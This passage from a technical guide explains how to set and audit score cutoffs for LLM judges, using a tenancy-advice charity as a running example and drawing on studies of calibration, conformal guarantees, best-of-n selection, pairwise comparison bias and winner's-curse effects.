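*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bx*)))

Here *x* is the score, and software chooses *a* and *b* to fit the labels. The labels don't need weights in this step if the charity picked replies at random within each band and the curve has roughly the right shape. If the curve fits badly, isotonic regression can estimate the chance instead, but it needs more labels.

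The final test needs new labels because the cutoff that looks best on one sample usually does so partly by luck. Most of the new labels can go to replies that pass. Checking neighbouring cutoffs also helps. Wang and colleagues, for example, repeated their offline comparison at 0.9 and 1.0 as well as 0.8. If the results change sharply between neighbouring cutoffs, a small shift in the judge's scoring could change them sharply too.

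### Safety margins in industrial measurement

Factories and laboratories have a similar problem when they test whether a part or sample meets a specification. Using the bar as the cutoff is equivalent to what OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to such decisions, calls "simple acceptance". The alternative is to add a safety margin called a guard band. IUPAC's entry *guard band* defines it as the interval between the specification limit and the acceptance limit, with a width that depends on the measurement uncertainty.

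One worked example in *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, uses a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty. The charity's judge has an error of 1 point, so the same rule would put the cutoff 2 points above the bar, at 10. A reply exactly at the bar would then pass only about 2% of the time, but about a quarter of the published replies would still be below the bar.

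The margin limits how often a borderline reply passes, but so many replies in this batch are below the required quality that the occasional mistaken passes still add up. Guard bands work much better with accurate instruments. If the judge's error were 0.2 points, the same rule would give a cutoff of 8.4, and a reply with that score would have a 95% chance of being acceptable.

Several of the other examples from UKAS accept an item only if its probability of false acceptance is at or below a set maximum. This is equivalent to the cost rule, because requiring *p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*) sets that maximum at *B* / (*A* + *B*). The calculated probability depends on whether it accounts for the rest of the batch as well as the judge's error. If the charity considered only the judge's error, a reply scoring 10 would seem to have a 2% chance of being below the bar, but the chance is 36% when the rest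 of the batch is included.

The OIML guide also assumes the user has already corrected for known systematic errors. For a judge, that means correcting its scores for severity before adding a margin.

### How many labels a cutoff needs

The most useful evidence comes from a slightly different kind of cutoff, applied to the judge's confidence in its verdict. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier, mostly on pairs of responses where one was better. They took the largest of Jev's probabilities as its confidence. If that reached the cutoff, they kept Jev's verdict. Otherwise they used GPT-6, which cost 277 times as much per judgment.

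These cutoffs therefore apply to confidence in a verdict, whatever the verdict is. For example, Jev can be 99% confident that a response is bad. The charity could use the same method to choose a cutoff, but a value such as 0.9 has no meaning for its scores.

Li and colleagues wanted the lowest cutoff that would lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for everything. They tried two rules. One used the measured loss on the labelled sample. The other used a pessimistic estimate of the loss:

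*d* − 1.645 × *s* / √*n* ≥ −0.02

Here *d* is the average difference in correctness between the combined system and GPT-6, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *n* is the number of labelled pairs. On one sample of 100 pairs, a cutoff of 0.9 lost exactly two points, so it met the first rule. The lower confidence bound at 0.9 was a loss of 4.3 points, so the second rule gave a cutoff of 0.95, which lost nothing on that sample.

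To compare the rules, the researchers drew 2,000 random samples from 1,850 labelled pairs, chose a cutoff on each sample and tested it on the remaining pairs:

| How the cutoff was chosen | Draws that lost more than two points |
|---|---|
| Measured loss, any number of labels | 40–50% |
| Lower confidence bound, 96 or 192 labels | About 5% |
| Lower confidence bound, separate cutoffs for two benchmarks, 96 labels | 0.6% |
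| The same, 192 labels | 0.1% |

Extra labels did not fix the first rule, because it picks the cheapest cutoff that seems to stay within the limit, which leaves no room for error. The results for the second rule are probably somewhat optimistic, because every sample and test came from the same pool.

A live test on two new sets of pairs supports the more cautious rule. With 100 labels for each set, the rule gave cutoffs of 0.95 and 0.99. On 570 other pairs, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while Jev alone reached 76.1%. But with such high cutoffs, GPT-6 had to judge 74% of the pairs, so the system saved only about a quarter of GPT-6's cost.

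The charity can apply the same idea to precision. In its labelled sample, 20 of the 39 replies scoring 9 or more were acceptable (51%), but the lower 95% confidence bound for similar future batches is about 37%. If the charity required a precision of 50%, it should choose a higher cutoff. But only 17 replies per batch score 9.5 or more, and the charity would need about 40 such replies to have an even chance of showing that the higher cutoff meets the requirement.

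Labeling more examples doesn't help if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Li and colleagues also asked Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether each of 200 general responses contained made-up information, without giving them a reference. This is much closer to the charity's task than the benchmark pairs. The models matched the human labels only 53.5 to 56% of the time, although their average confidence was at least 0.91. Jev was just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so no cutoff could separate its mistakes from its correct judgments.

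### When the default is not the best setting

A judge often comes with a cutoff that its developers chose for other data. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 attempts by AI agents at tasks on Android phones, then tested six judging methods. One method divides a task into the steps it requires and, by default, counts an attempt as successful only if the judge thinks the agent completed every step.

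With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the default of requiring every step was right 78.1% of the time. Requiring only 80% of the steps raised accuracy to 81.2%. Precision fell from 92.3% to 85.6%, while recall rose from 63.8% to 77.4%. The judge was wrong about individual steps often enough that requiring all of them rejected many successful attempts. These figures come from the same attempts used to compare the settings, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

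They also counted how many of the six methods judged an attempt successful. Each cutoff on that count gives a different operating point, meaning a particular combination of precision and recall:

| Votes required | Precision with GPT-5-mini | Recall with GPT-5-mini | Precision with Qwen2.5-VL | Recall with Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 79.9% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.7% |
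| 5 | 95.1% | 67.4% | 87.1% | 87.8% |

The choice between these cutoffs depends on how much worse a false accept is than a false reject. People had labelled 492 of the attempts successful. If the GPT-5-mini percentages apply to all of them, moving from three votes to four prevents about 18 false accepts and adds about 45 false rejects. Moving from four to five prevents about 16 more false accepts and adds about 82 more false rejects. Four votes are therefore best if a false accept is roughly 2.5 to 5 times as bad as a false reject. With Qwen, even five votes gave lower precision than three did with GPT-5-mini.

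Asking the judge how confident it was didn't produce a usable score. In the simplest of the six methods, the judge rated its confidence as high, medium or low, and every model chose high for 95 to 100% of its verdicts.

### Separate cutoffs for separate tasks

Different topics may need different cutoffs, because the same score can mean different things on two topics even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose replies about deposits have an average quality of 7 and replies about eviction an average of 6, with the same spread as before. A deposit reply that scores 9 has a 50% chance of being acceptable. An eviction reply needs a 10 for the same chance, because high scores on that topic are more often overestimates.

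Separate cutoffs make a good reply less likely to appear for tenants facing eviction. The charity could improve those replies or have an adviser check more of them, but lowering the eviction cutoff would only give those tenants worse advice.

The right cutoff can vary a lot between tasks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, Li and colleagues could accept every Jev verdict on RewardBench, but they needed a cutoff of 0.8 on HaluEval, a test for made-up information, and 0.99 on the harder JudgeBench.

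A single cutoff can look safe because most of the sample comes from the easier task. When GPT-5.6 was the stronger judge, the measured-loss rule set the cutoff at 0.7 using 96 pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench. On new pairs, accuracy was 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6's on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, a loss that an average over both would have hidden.

The charity can't collect 100 labels for every possible topic. It could start with a few broad groups that differ in difficulty or risk, and split a group further only when its labels show a clear difference within it. A cutoff also applies only to the form of question used to set it. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probability for the same answer changed by an average of 0.055 when they asked a true-or-false question instead of offering two labels.

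### Referring uncertain replies to a person

The charity can also divide replies into three groups: publish, discard and refer to an adviser. Suppose a referral costs *r* and the adviser always decides correctly. Publishing without a check is cheaper than referral when (1 − *p*) × *A* < *r*, and discarding is cheaper when *p* × *B* < *r*. This gives two cutoffs:

- publish if *p* > 1 − *r* / *A*
- discard if *p* < *r* / *B*

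Replies that score between the two cutoffs go to the adviser. If referral is so expensive that the cutoffs cross, the ordinary two-way rule is better. Li and colleagues cite Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001) for cutoffs based on costs but didn't use such cutoffs themselves.

Suppose publishing a bad reply costs the charity £60, losing a good one costs £20 and a check costs £5. The charity should publish a reply unchecked only if it has at least a 92% chance of being acceptable, and discard it if the chance is below 25%. In the running example, no score reaches 92%, and 25% corresponds to a score of about 8.5. The adviser would therefore read every reply above that score, about 74 per batch, and approve about 30.

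This would cost about £1,100, including the cost of the good replies it misses. Publishing nothing would cost about £1,340, and publishing every reply that scored 9 or more without checking any of them would cost about £2,060. The judge is useful here because it saves the adviser from reading the other 926 replies.

A stronger model could replace the adviser if it makes different mistakes. In the main test by Li and colleagues, Jev passed 31.5% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6, and those pairs contained 85% of Jev's errors. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone.

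Rao and Callison-Burch had less success with cheaper models as the second judge. On the decision models' most confident errors, the cheaper judges gave the same wrong verdict more than 85% of the time, compared with about half if their errors had been independent. Even with ideal cutoffs, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. For the charity, a second model of similar strength would probably save money but miss most of the mistakes that matter.

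### Guarantees on the error rate

A confidence bound can also turn a cutoff into a statistical guarantee. The charity might want to be 95% sure that no more than 10% of the replies it publishes without a check are bad. If it labels *n* replies above a cutoff and finds no bad ones, it needs *n* to be large enough that a 10% error rate would rarely produce such a clean sample:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 29 labels. If one of the labelled replies is bad, the charity needs 46, and if two are bad, it needs 61.

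Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, applied this kind of bound to judges that checked whether answers to factual questions were correct. Their program measures the uncertainty of the judge's verdict and accepts the verdict if the uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise it searches the web and reruns the judge with the top three results. If the uncertainty is still too high, the program abstains and marks the answer for a person to review.

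The researchers chose the two uncertainty cutoffs on 1,000 labelled answers and tested them on another 1,000. They repeated this with 100 random splits for each of 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. The average error rate among accepted verdicts was at or below the target in every combination, though individual splits may have exceeded it. The labels came from another model that could see the reference answers, so they contain some mistakes.

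A strict target can leave very little for the judge to decide. With Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the judge, these are the shares of verdicts the program accepted:

| Dataset | 5% error target | 10% error target | 20% error target | 20% target without web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 63% | 100% | 59% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 2% | 82% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 4% | 74% | 5% |

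Web search helped because these questions have factual answers. It could help the charity's judge check a legal deadline, but not whether a reply is clear or suits a worried tenant.

The proof covers a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance. Searching many pairs for the best one weakens the guarantee, because a pair may pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs tried. The charity could more simply choose a cutoff using one set of labels and calculate the bound using another.

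Sometimes no judge could meet the target without withholding most outputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum for the share that a program must withhold:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Here μ is the error rate when nothing is withheld, and α is the target. In the charity's batch, 93.3% of the replies are below the bar, so a 10% target means withholding at least 92.6% of them. Even with a perfect judge, the charity could publish at most 74 replies, 67 good and 7 bad. It makes sense to calculate this limit before spending money on a better judge.

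Kotte studied conformal risk control, a family of methods that use labelled data to keep an error rate below a target without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. The methods do assume that the labelled outputs and the later ones come from the same source. Kotte tested them on models that extract information and answer questions, not on judges. When he applied cutoffs from one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the target, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cutoff after each output didn't solve the problem. A monitor given the correct answer to every item certified none of the 16, but the charity would have to label every output to use such a monitor.

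Smaller changes may do less harm. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months and found that many of the top results had changed. Error rates with the old cutoffs stayed below the target on both datasets they checked. But they used the same questions and answers, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if tenants began asking about a new law.

Like an average, an overall guarantee can hide poor results on one topic. *SHIFT-JEV* notes that some conformal methods provide a separate guarantee for each group, which would require enough labels from each one. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring drift over a rolling window and setting the cutoffs again once drift exceeds a limit. According to *CS-WCP* (2026), a conformal guarantee does not establish that a judge is unbiased, accurate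 or suitable for making decisions alone.

### Quotas when there are no labels

Without labels, the charity can't estimate the chance that a reply is acceptable. It could instead set a quota for each topic, such as the best 4% of replies. A quota depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still select the same replies if a new judge scored every reply a point lower. In the running example, the top 39 replies are the ones a cutoff of 9 would select, so the precision is also 51%.

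The problem comes when the quality of the whole batch changes. Suppose the charity keeps a quota of 39 and a cutoff of 9 for two other batches of 1,000 replies:

| Average quality | Replies that meet the bar | Published with the quota | Published with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 39 | 2 |
| 8 | 500 | 39 | 240 |

The quota publishes 39 replies from the bad batch, at least 38 of them below the bar, and leaves out more than 460 acceptable replies from the good batch. A fixed cutoff publishes fewer replies than the quota from the bad batch and more from the good one, provided the judge's severity hasn't changed.

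Equal quotas for every topic have the same fault on a smaller scale. If the model writes well about deposits and badly about eviction, the charity will still publish equal numbers of outputs on each.

The charity could get some protection by combining the two methods and publishing only replies that are in the top 4% and score at least 8. This would reduce the 39 replies in the bad batch to about 17. That is still far too many, so an adviser should read a few of the selected replies before they go online. If 20 random ones are all unacceptable, the charity can be fairly sure that at least 86% of replies selected this way are bad.

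### Cutoffs chosen by what happens next

Developers who filter training data can often choose a cutoff without labelling any data. They try several cutoffs, train a model on the data that passes each one, and compare the models.

In an early example, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to score about 52,000 training examples from 0 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on the smaller set generally did better than one trained on all the examples. But the filter removed a larger share of the coding examples than of the rest, and the model's coding improved less. Separate cutoffs or quotas for each task can prevent this kind of problem.

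Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used the same approach on web pages in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Llama 3 70B scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those scores rated the whole collection. The researchers compared models trained on pages selected with different cutoffs and chose 3 for the filtered set, FineWeb-Edu. Higher cutoffs improved results on tests of knowledge but worsened them on some tests of common sense, so the best cutoff depended on what the model was for.

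Fixed cutoffs are still used to select training data, as in the earlier examples of *LegalOne* and *FineInstructions*. Judges now also supply rewards during training, where a false accept rewards a model for a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues trained phone agents with different judges and measured how many tasks the agents could complete afterward. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were equally accurate as judges, at 88.8%, but GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7%, compared with 80.2% for Qwen2.5-VL.

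At its best point in training, the agent rewarded by GPT-5.2 completed 42.6% of the easier tasks, and the one rewarded by Qwen completed 39.9%. By the end of training, the two were level on the full set of tasks. This is weak evidence that false accepts do more harm than false rejects in this kind of training.

Results of this kind measure the effect of the whole selected set, so a cutoff can work well even if many individual examples are poor. They are less useful to the charity, which would have to publish bad advice to find out which cutoff lets too much of it through. Even then, a tenant who misses a deadline because of that advice may never report the mistake.

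## Picking the highest-scored output instead of using a cutoff

The charity's model drafts five replies to each question, but the website needs only one. The charity could publish the highest-scored reply to each of its 200 questions, instead of every reply that reaches a fixed score. This is called best-of-n selection, where *n* is the number of candidates for one prompt.

Ranking suits any system that must always return an answer, such as a chatbot. It also avoids some problems with severity, since a judge that scores replies about eviction more harshly than replies about deposits can still rank the five replies to an eviction question correctly.

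### What ranking loses

Take the batch with an average quality of 6.5, a bar of 8 and a judge with an error of 1 point. Suppose for now that the replies to one question vary as much as the whole batch does:

| Rule | Questions with a published reply | Acceptable replies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the best-scored reply to every question | 200 | 42 | 21% |
| Publish it only if it scores 8 or more | 108 | 36 | 33% |
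| Publish it only if it scores 9 or more | 36 | 19 | 52% |

For about 140 of the 200 questions, none of the five replies meets the bar. Publishing the highest-scored reply would mean publishing a bad reply to each of these questions, even with a perfect judge, because this method always selects one.

The charity can fix this by ranking the replies, then applying a minimum score to the top one. A minimum of 8 removes 92 replies, only about six of which were acceptable. The precision is close to that of a cutoff alone, which was 51% at a cutoff of 9. Ranking is mainly useful for choosing which reply to show when several pass.

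The minimum score should rise with the number of drafts. Suppose every draft for one question has a true quality of 6. As with retries, extra drafts raise the chance that at least one scores 8 or more by luck, from 2.3% with one draft to 11% with five and 37% with 20. To keep the risk at 2.3%, the charity would need a minimum of about 8.6 with five drafts and just over 9 with 20.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, tested this combination. They trained a scoring model on choices that included rejecting every text, so that a score of zero marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable. They then used a small language model to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. On 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable texts that the scoring model accepted rose from 104 with one draft per prompt to 210 with the highest-scored of 32 drafts. Average quality also rose.

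They set the minimum, τ, from scores on prompts where the language model rarely produced anything acceptable:

*F*(τ)ⁿ = *F*(0)

*F* is the share of those scores at or below a given value. The formula sets the minimum score so that the best of *n* drafts is as likely to fail as a single draft is with a minimum of zero. That minimum was 0.26 for four drafts and 0.75 for 32. Drafting in two batches of 16, and stopping after the first if it contained a passing draft, cut the false accepts from 210 to 63. Average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. A sentiment classifier with added noise stood in for human raters, and the task was very simple, so the benefit may differ in size for tenancy advice.

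### A judge that agrees overall but picks badly

Picking the highest-scored output works only if the judge can tell apart answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a respectable correlation with reference scores does not guarantee this.

The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 at temperature 0. Landesberg compared these scores with existing reference scores for the same answers and found an overall correlation of 0.47.

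The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (*J* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*)

*J* is the average reference score of the answers the judge picks, *A* is the average for answers picked at random, and *B* is the average for the best answer to each prompt. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

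To see why, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores of its four answers, for both the judge and the reference, which left only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The correlation between the judge's differences and the reference's was 0.27.

| Source of variance | Judge's scores | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompts | 74% | 81% |
| Differences between answers to the same prompt | 26% | 19% |

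Together, these figures imply that about 0.41 of the 0.47 correlation comes from agreement about which prompts get good answers, and only about 0.06 from agreement about which answer to a prompt is better.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) gives an extreme example from machine translation. It examined 26 automatic measures of translation quality, including one that sees only the original text. That measure gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them. Its overall correlation with human scores was still 0.262, which placed it 13th, but its correlation among translations of the same sentence was zero. *Ties Matter* (2023) notes that the annual competition for such measures has historically calculated correlations separately for each source sentence, which avoids this problem.

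GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. It used only about 20 values on the 100-point scale. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the program chose between them at random. Some tied answers were probably equally good, since two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions.

Finer scores can break these ties but don't guarantee better choices. On 500 of the prompts, averaging five runs reduced the share with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two answers when their scores were close raised accuracy to 51.0%, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

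In a simple model where scores and quality both follow bell curves and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. The winner's quality exceeds the average by that correlation times the gain a perfect judge would achieve. The model predicts 27% recovery for GPT-5. Actual recovery was lower, and Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties. Landesberg also suggests that a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 should be enough for 25% recovery. GPT-5 had a higher correlation but recovered less than 25%, so that threshold looks too low.

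### How far the result generalizes

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, but a good judge can still be useful for ranking. Correcting the scores to match the reference scale raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but barely changed recovery, because the correction kept the answers in the same order apart from ties.

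Easy comparisons can make a judge look much better. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the other four answers apart. The charity should therefore test its judge on drafts from the model it uses.

The closest test to the charity's pipeline drew four answers from one model for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.70 overall but only 0.29 within prompts, and recovery was 2.2%. The test covered only 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain. The share of variance between answers to the same prompt also depends on the task. On a set of maths problems with 32 answers each, 70% of the variance in correctness was between answers to the same problem. The overall and within-problem correlations were closer there,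 at 0.38 and 0.30, but recovery was still only about 30%.

### One cutoff partly selects prompts

The same split affects a fixed cutoff. Suppose 74% of the variance in the charity's scores is between questions, as it was for GPT-5. A cutoff of 8 still passes 144 of the 1,000 replies, but they answer only about 61 questions, compared with 108 if none of the variance were between questions. All five drafts pass for about seven questions, and none pass for about 139.

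The charity wants some of this, because it shouldn't publish a reply to a question the model can't answer. But the judge might also score all replies about eviction lower because the topic is complicated or the replies are full of caveats. The cutoff would then leave out a whole topic for reasons unrelated to quality. The charity can't tell from the judge's scores which explanation is right, so it needs advisers to rate replies to both high-scoring and low-scoring questions.

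It should also calculate the judge's agreement with its advisers across all replies, which is relevant to a cutoff that applies to every question, and within questions, which is relevant to choosing between drafts. Measuring agreement within questions requires advisers to rate several drafts of the same reply, which a random sample of 100 replies would rarely include.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

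If pointwise scores tie, the charity could ask the judge which of two replies is better. Landesberg had GPT-5 do this for 7,000 pairs that it had also scored separately:

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not. When GPT-5 compared the outputs directly, it chose one in almost all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect a difference that its separate scores did not show.

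The improvement may be smaller in practice. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. When Landesberg combined the available comparisons to choose among four answers, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any prompts had all six possible comparisons.

In a stricter test that did make all six comparisons, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with direct comparison and 26.2% with separate scores, while GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8%. Direct comparison also used at least twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and the small sample may be unusual, since GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was 21.0% in the main study.

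Judges also make errors when they compare outputs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length, once in each order. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

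Letting the judge declare a tie did not reliably make its verdicts in the two orders agree more often, and in six of eight settings they agreed less often. Disagreement was lowest when the judges compared one criterion at a time, wrote an analysis first and could declare a tie. That combination reduced disagreement by 44 to 65% compared with judging each criterion without the analysis or the tie option. But it left few clear winners, because the same summary won in both orders in only 9 to 29% of comparisons. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the more consistent verdicts were not necessarily more accurate.

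A verdict that changes when the two replies are swapped is less reliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), such verdicts matched the correct answer only 47 to 51% of the time, compared with 60 to 69% for verdicts that stayed the same. The charity should run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie. Scoring replies separately doesn't eliminate order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favour scores at particular positions in the rubric's list. For most models, using a few random orderings of the list reduced the error.

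Comparing every pair of five drafts in both orders takes 20 calls, where separate scoring takes five. A knockout tournament needs only four matches, or eight calls. Another option, which *OpenDeepThink* (2026) uses, is to compare each candidate with four random others and combine the results with a Bradley–Terry model:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

The model finds strengths, *s*, that best explain who beat whom, so a candidate gets more credit for beating a strong opponent. Adding 10 to every strength would leave all the probabilities the same, so the strengths have no fixed zero, and the charity would still need a separate pointwise score to apply a minimum.

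Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested knockout tournaments among eight answers. In every match, five judges voted, each considering one aspect such as logical soundness. For GPT-5.2's answers to AIME competition maths problems, the tournament's winner was correct 82.7% of the time. When the same judges approved or rejected each answer separately, the most approved answer was correct 78.0% of the time. But when all five votes were on which answer was better in general, the tournament's winner was correct only 69.3% of the time, so comparing answers did not help unless the judges had specific aspects to compare.

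The aspect tournament used up to about four times as many input tokens as separate approval. Most of the tasks had checkable answers, and the researchers did not test long-form writing, which is closer to the charity's replies.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest score overstates the quality of the reply that received it, because of the same regression to the mean that affects replies above a cutoff. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse when it comes from choosing the best of several noisy estimates.

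Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. For independent errors that average out to zero, it is:

average overstatement = (1 − *R*) × σₓ × *M*(*n*)

σₓ is the standard deviation of the scores among candidates for one prompt, and *R* is the reliability of the scores among those candidates. *M*(*n*) is the average highest value in *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five and 1.77 for 16. On average, the highest-scored candidate scores σₓ × *M*(*n*) above the candidates' mean, but only a share *R* of that lead reflects better quality.

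In the charity's first example, σₓ is 1.41 and *R* is 0.5. The highest-scored of five drafts has an average score of 8.1 and an average quality of 7.3, so the score overstates quality by 0.8. With 16 drafts, the winner's average score is 9.0 and its average quality is 7.8. More drafts produce better winners, but the winner's score rises twice as fast as its quality. If the five drafts in the first case had all been equally good, the winner's score would still overstate its quality by more than a point on average.

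The charity can remove part of the error by scoring the winner again and checking the new score against the minimum. With the earlier mix of stable errors (0.6) and repeat noise (0.8), the second score would average about 7.6, which is still 0.3 too high because of the stable errors.

### Repeated selection in self-improvement loops

The winner's curse can build up when a program selects repeatedly. The charity might, for example, have a model rewrite its drafting instructions many times, keeping each new version whose replies score better. Hu and Tang studied loops of this kind, in which a Qwen model proposed four rewrites of its own instructions each round. The program tested them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages and solving school maths problems.

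The researchers also tested the final instructions on 600 separate questions. In the preregistered study, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the loop chose instructions using 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. Using more questions produced larger real improvements in question classification but not in maths.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not solve the problem. With 16 questions, Hu and Tang compared three alternatives with simply keeping whatever scored better:

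- A rule that used earlier trials to estimate whether the improvement was real ended 2.1 points lower on average.
- Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower.
- Requiring a statistically significant improvement gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points on question classification, for a smaller and a larger model.

The first two differences could be chance, but neither rule reliably improved on the simple one. One possible reason is that the current instructions' score on those 16 questions is also partly luck. A new version has to beat that inflated score, so the simple rule may already be stricter than it seems.

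The better remedy was to test the first and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported improvement and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still large compared with many real improvements.

A fixed program checked every answer, so these errors came from small test sets, not from judges. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how far a judge's scores would be inflated. Repeat noise would probably add to the problem. The loop could also drift towards something the judge overrates, such as longer replies, and scoring fresh questions with the same judge would not reveal this. To detect it, the charity would need its advisers to rate replies written with the old and new instructions without knowing which were which.

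## Auditing what the cutoff let through

The charity can't tell from the judge's scores how many bad replies have reached its website, or how many good ones it has thrown away. To estimate these numbers, people have to read samples of both the published and the discarded replies.

### Sampling published and discarded replies

Suppose the charity has processed ten batches like the earlier one, 10,000 replies in all, with a cutoff of 9. It published 390 and discarded 9,610. An audit then has four steps:

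1. Draw 100 published replies and 200 discarded ones at random.
2. Shuffle them together and remove the scores, so the advisers can't tell which were published.
3. Have the advisers label each reply acceptable or unacceptable.
4. Calculate the acceptable share of each sample with a 95% interval, and multiply it by the size of the group.

The result might look like this:

| | Replies | Labelled | Acceptable | Share acceptable | Estimated acceptable replies |
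|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 390 | 100 | 51 | 51% (41–61%) | 199 (160–240) |
| Discarded | 9,610 | 200 | 10 | 5% (3–9%) | 480 (260–860) |

Precision is 51%, and recall is about 29% (199 out of 679). Recall is less certain, because the interval for discarded replies alone means it could be anywhere from 19% to 43%. These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when a sample contains few acceptable replies.

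If the charity labelled only published replies, it would learn nothing about the 480 good ones it discarded. In the earlier batch, raising the cutoff from 8 to 10 more than doubled precision but discarded nearly all the good replies. An audit of published replies would show only the gain in precision. Tenants wouldn't report the loss either, because they would never have seen the discarded replies. For the same reason, Rohlfs and colleagues couldn't count the problems that MagicSchool's evaluators missed.

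### Repeating the audit

The charity should repeat the audit whenever it changes the judge, the rubric, the cutoff or the model that writes the replies. It should also repeat it at regular intervals, because tenants' questions change. The anchor-set monitor described earlier detects changes in the judge but not in the replies.

FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) summarizes Netflix's account of a judge that checks one-sentence explanations of why it recommends a title. During a trial, the system handled hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. People rescore about 300 outputs a week, and the team retunes the judge if it has drifted from their ratings. A person must approve any change to the rubric. Another model compares the judge's reasons for rejecting an explanation with the reasons human raters wrote, which can reveal when the judge reached the right verdict for the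 wrong reasons.

A random sample of 300 is about as informative for 300,000 outputs as for 10,000, because the uncertainty depends mainly on how many outputs are labeled. If 285 of the 300 are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from 92% to 97%. A sample of this size can reveal a large drop in quality, but a fall from 95% to 92% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between weekly samples.

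### Correcting the pass rate for known errors

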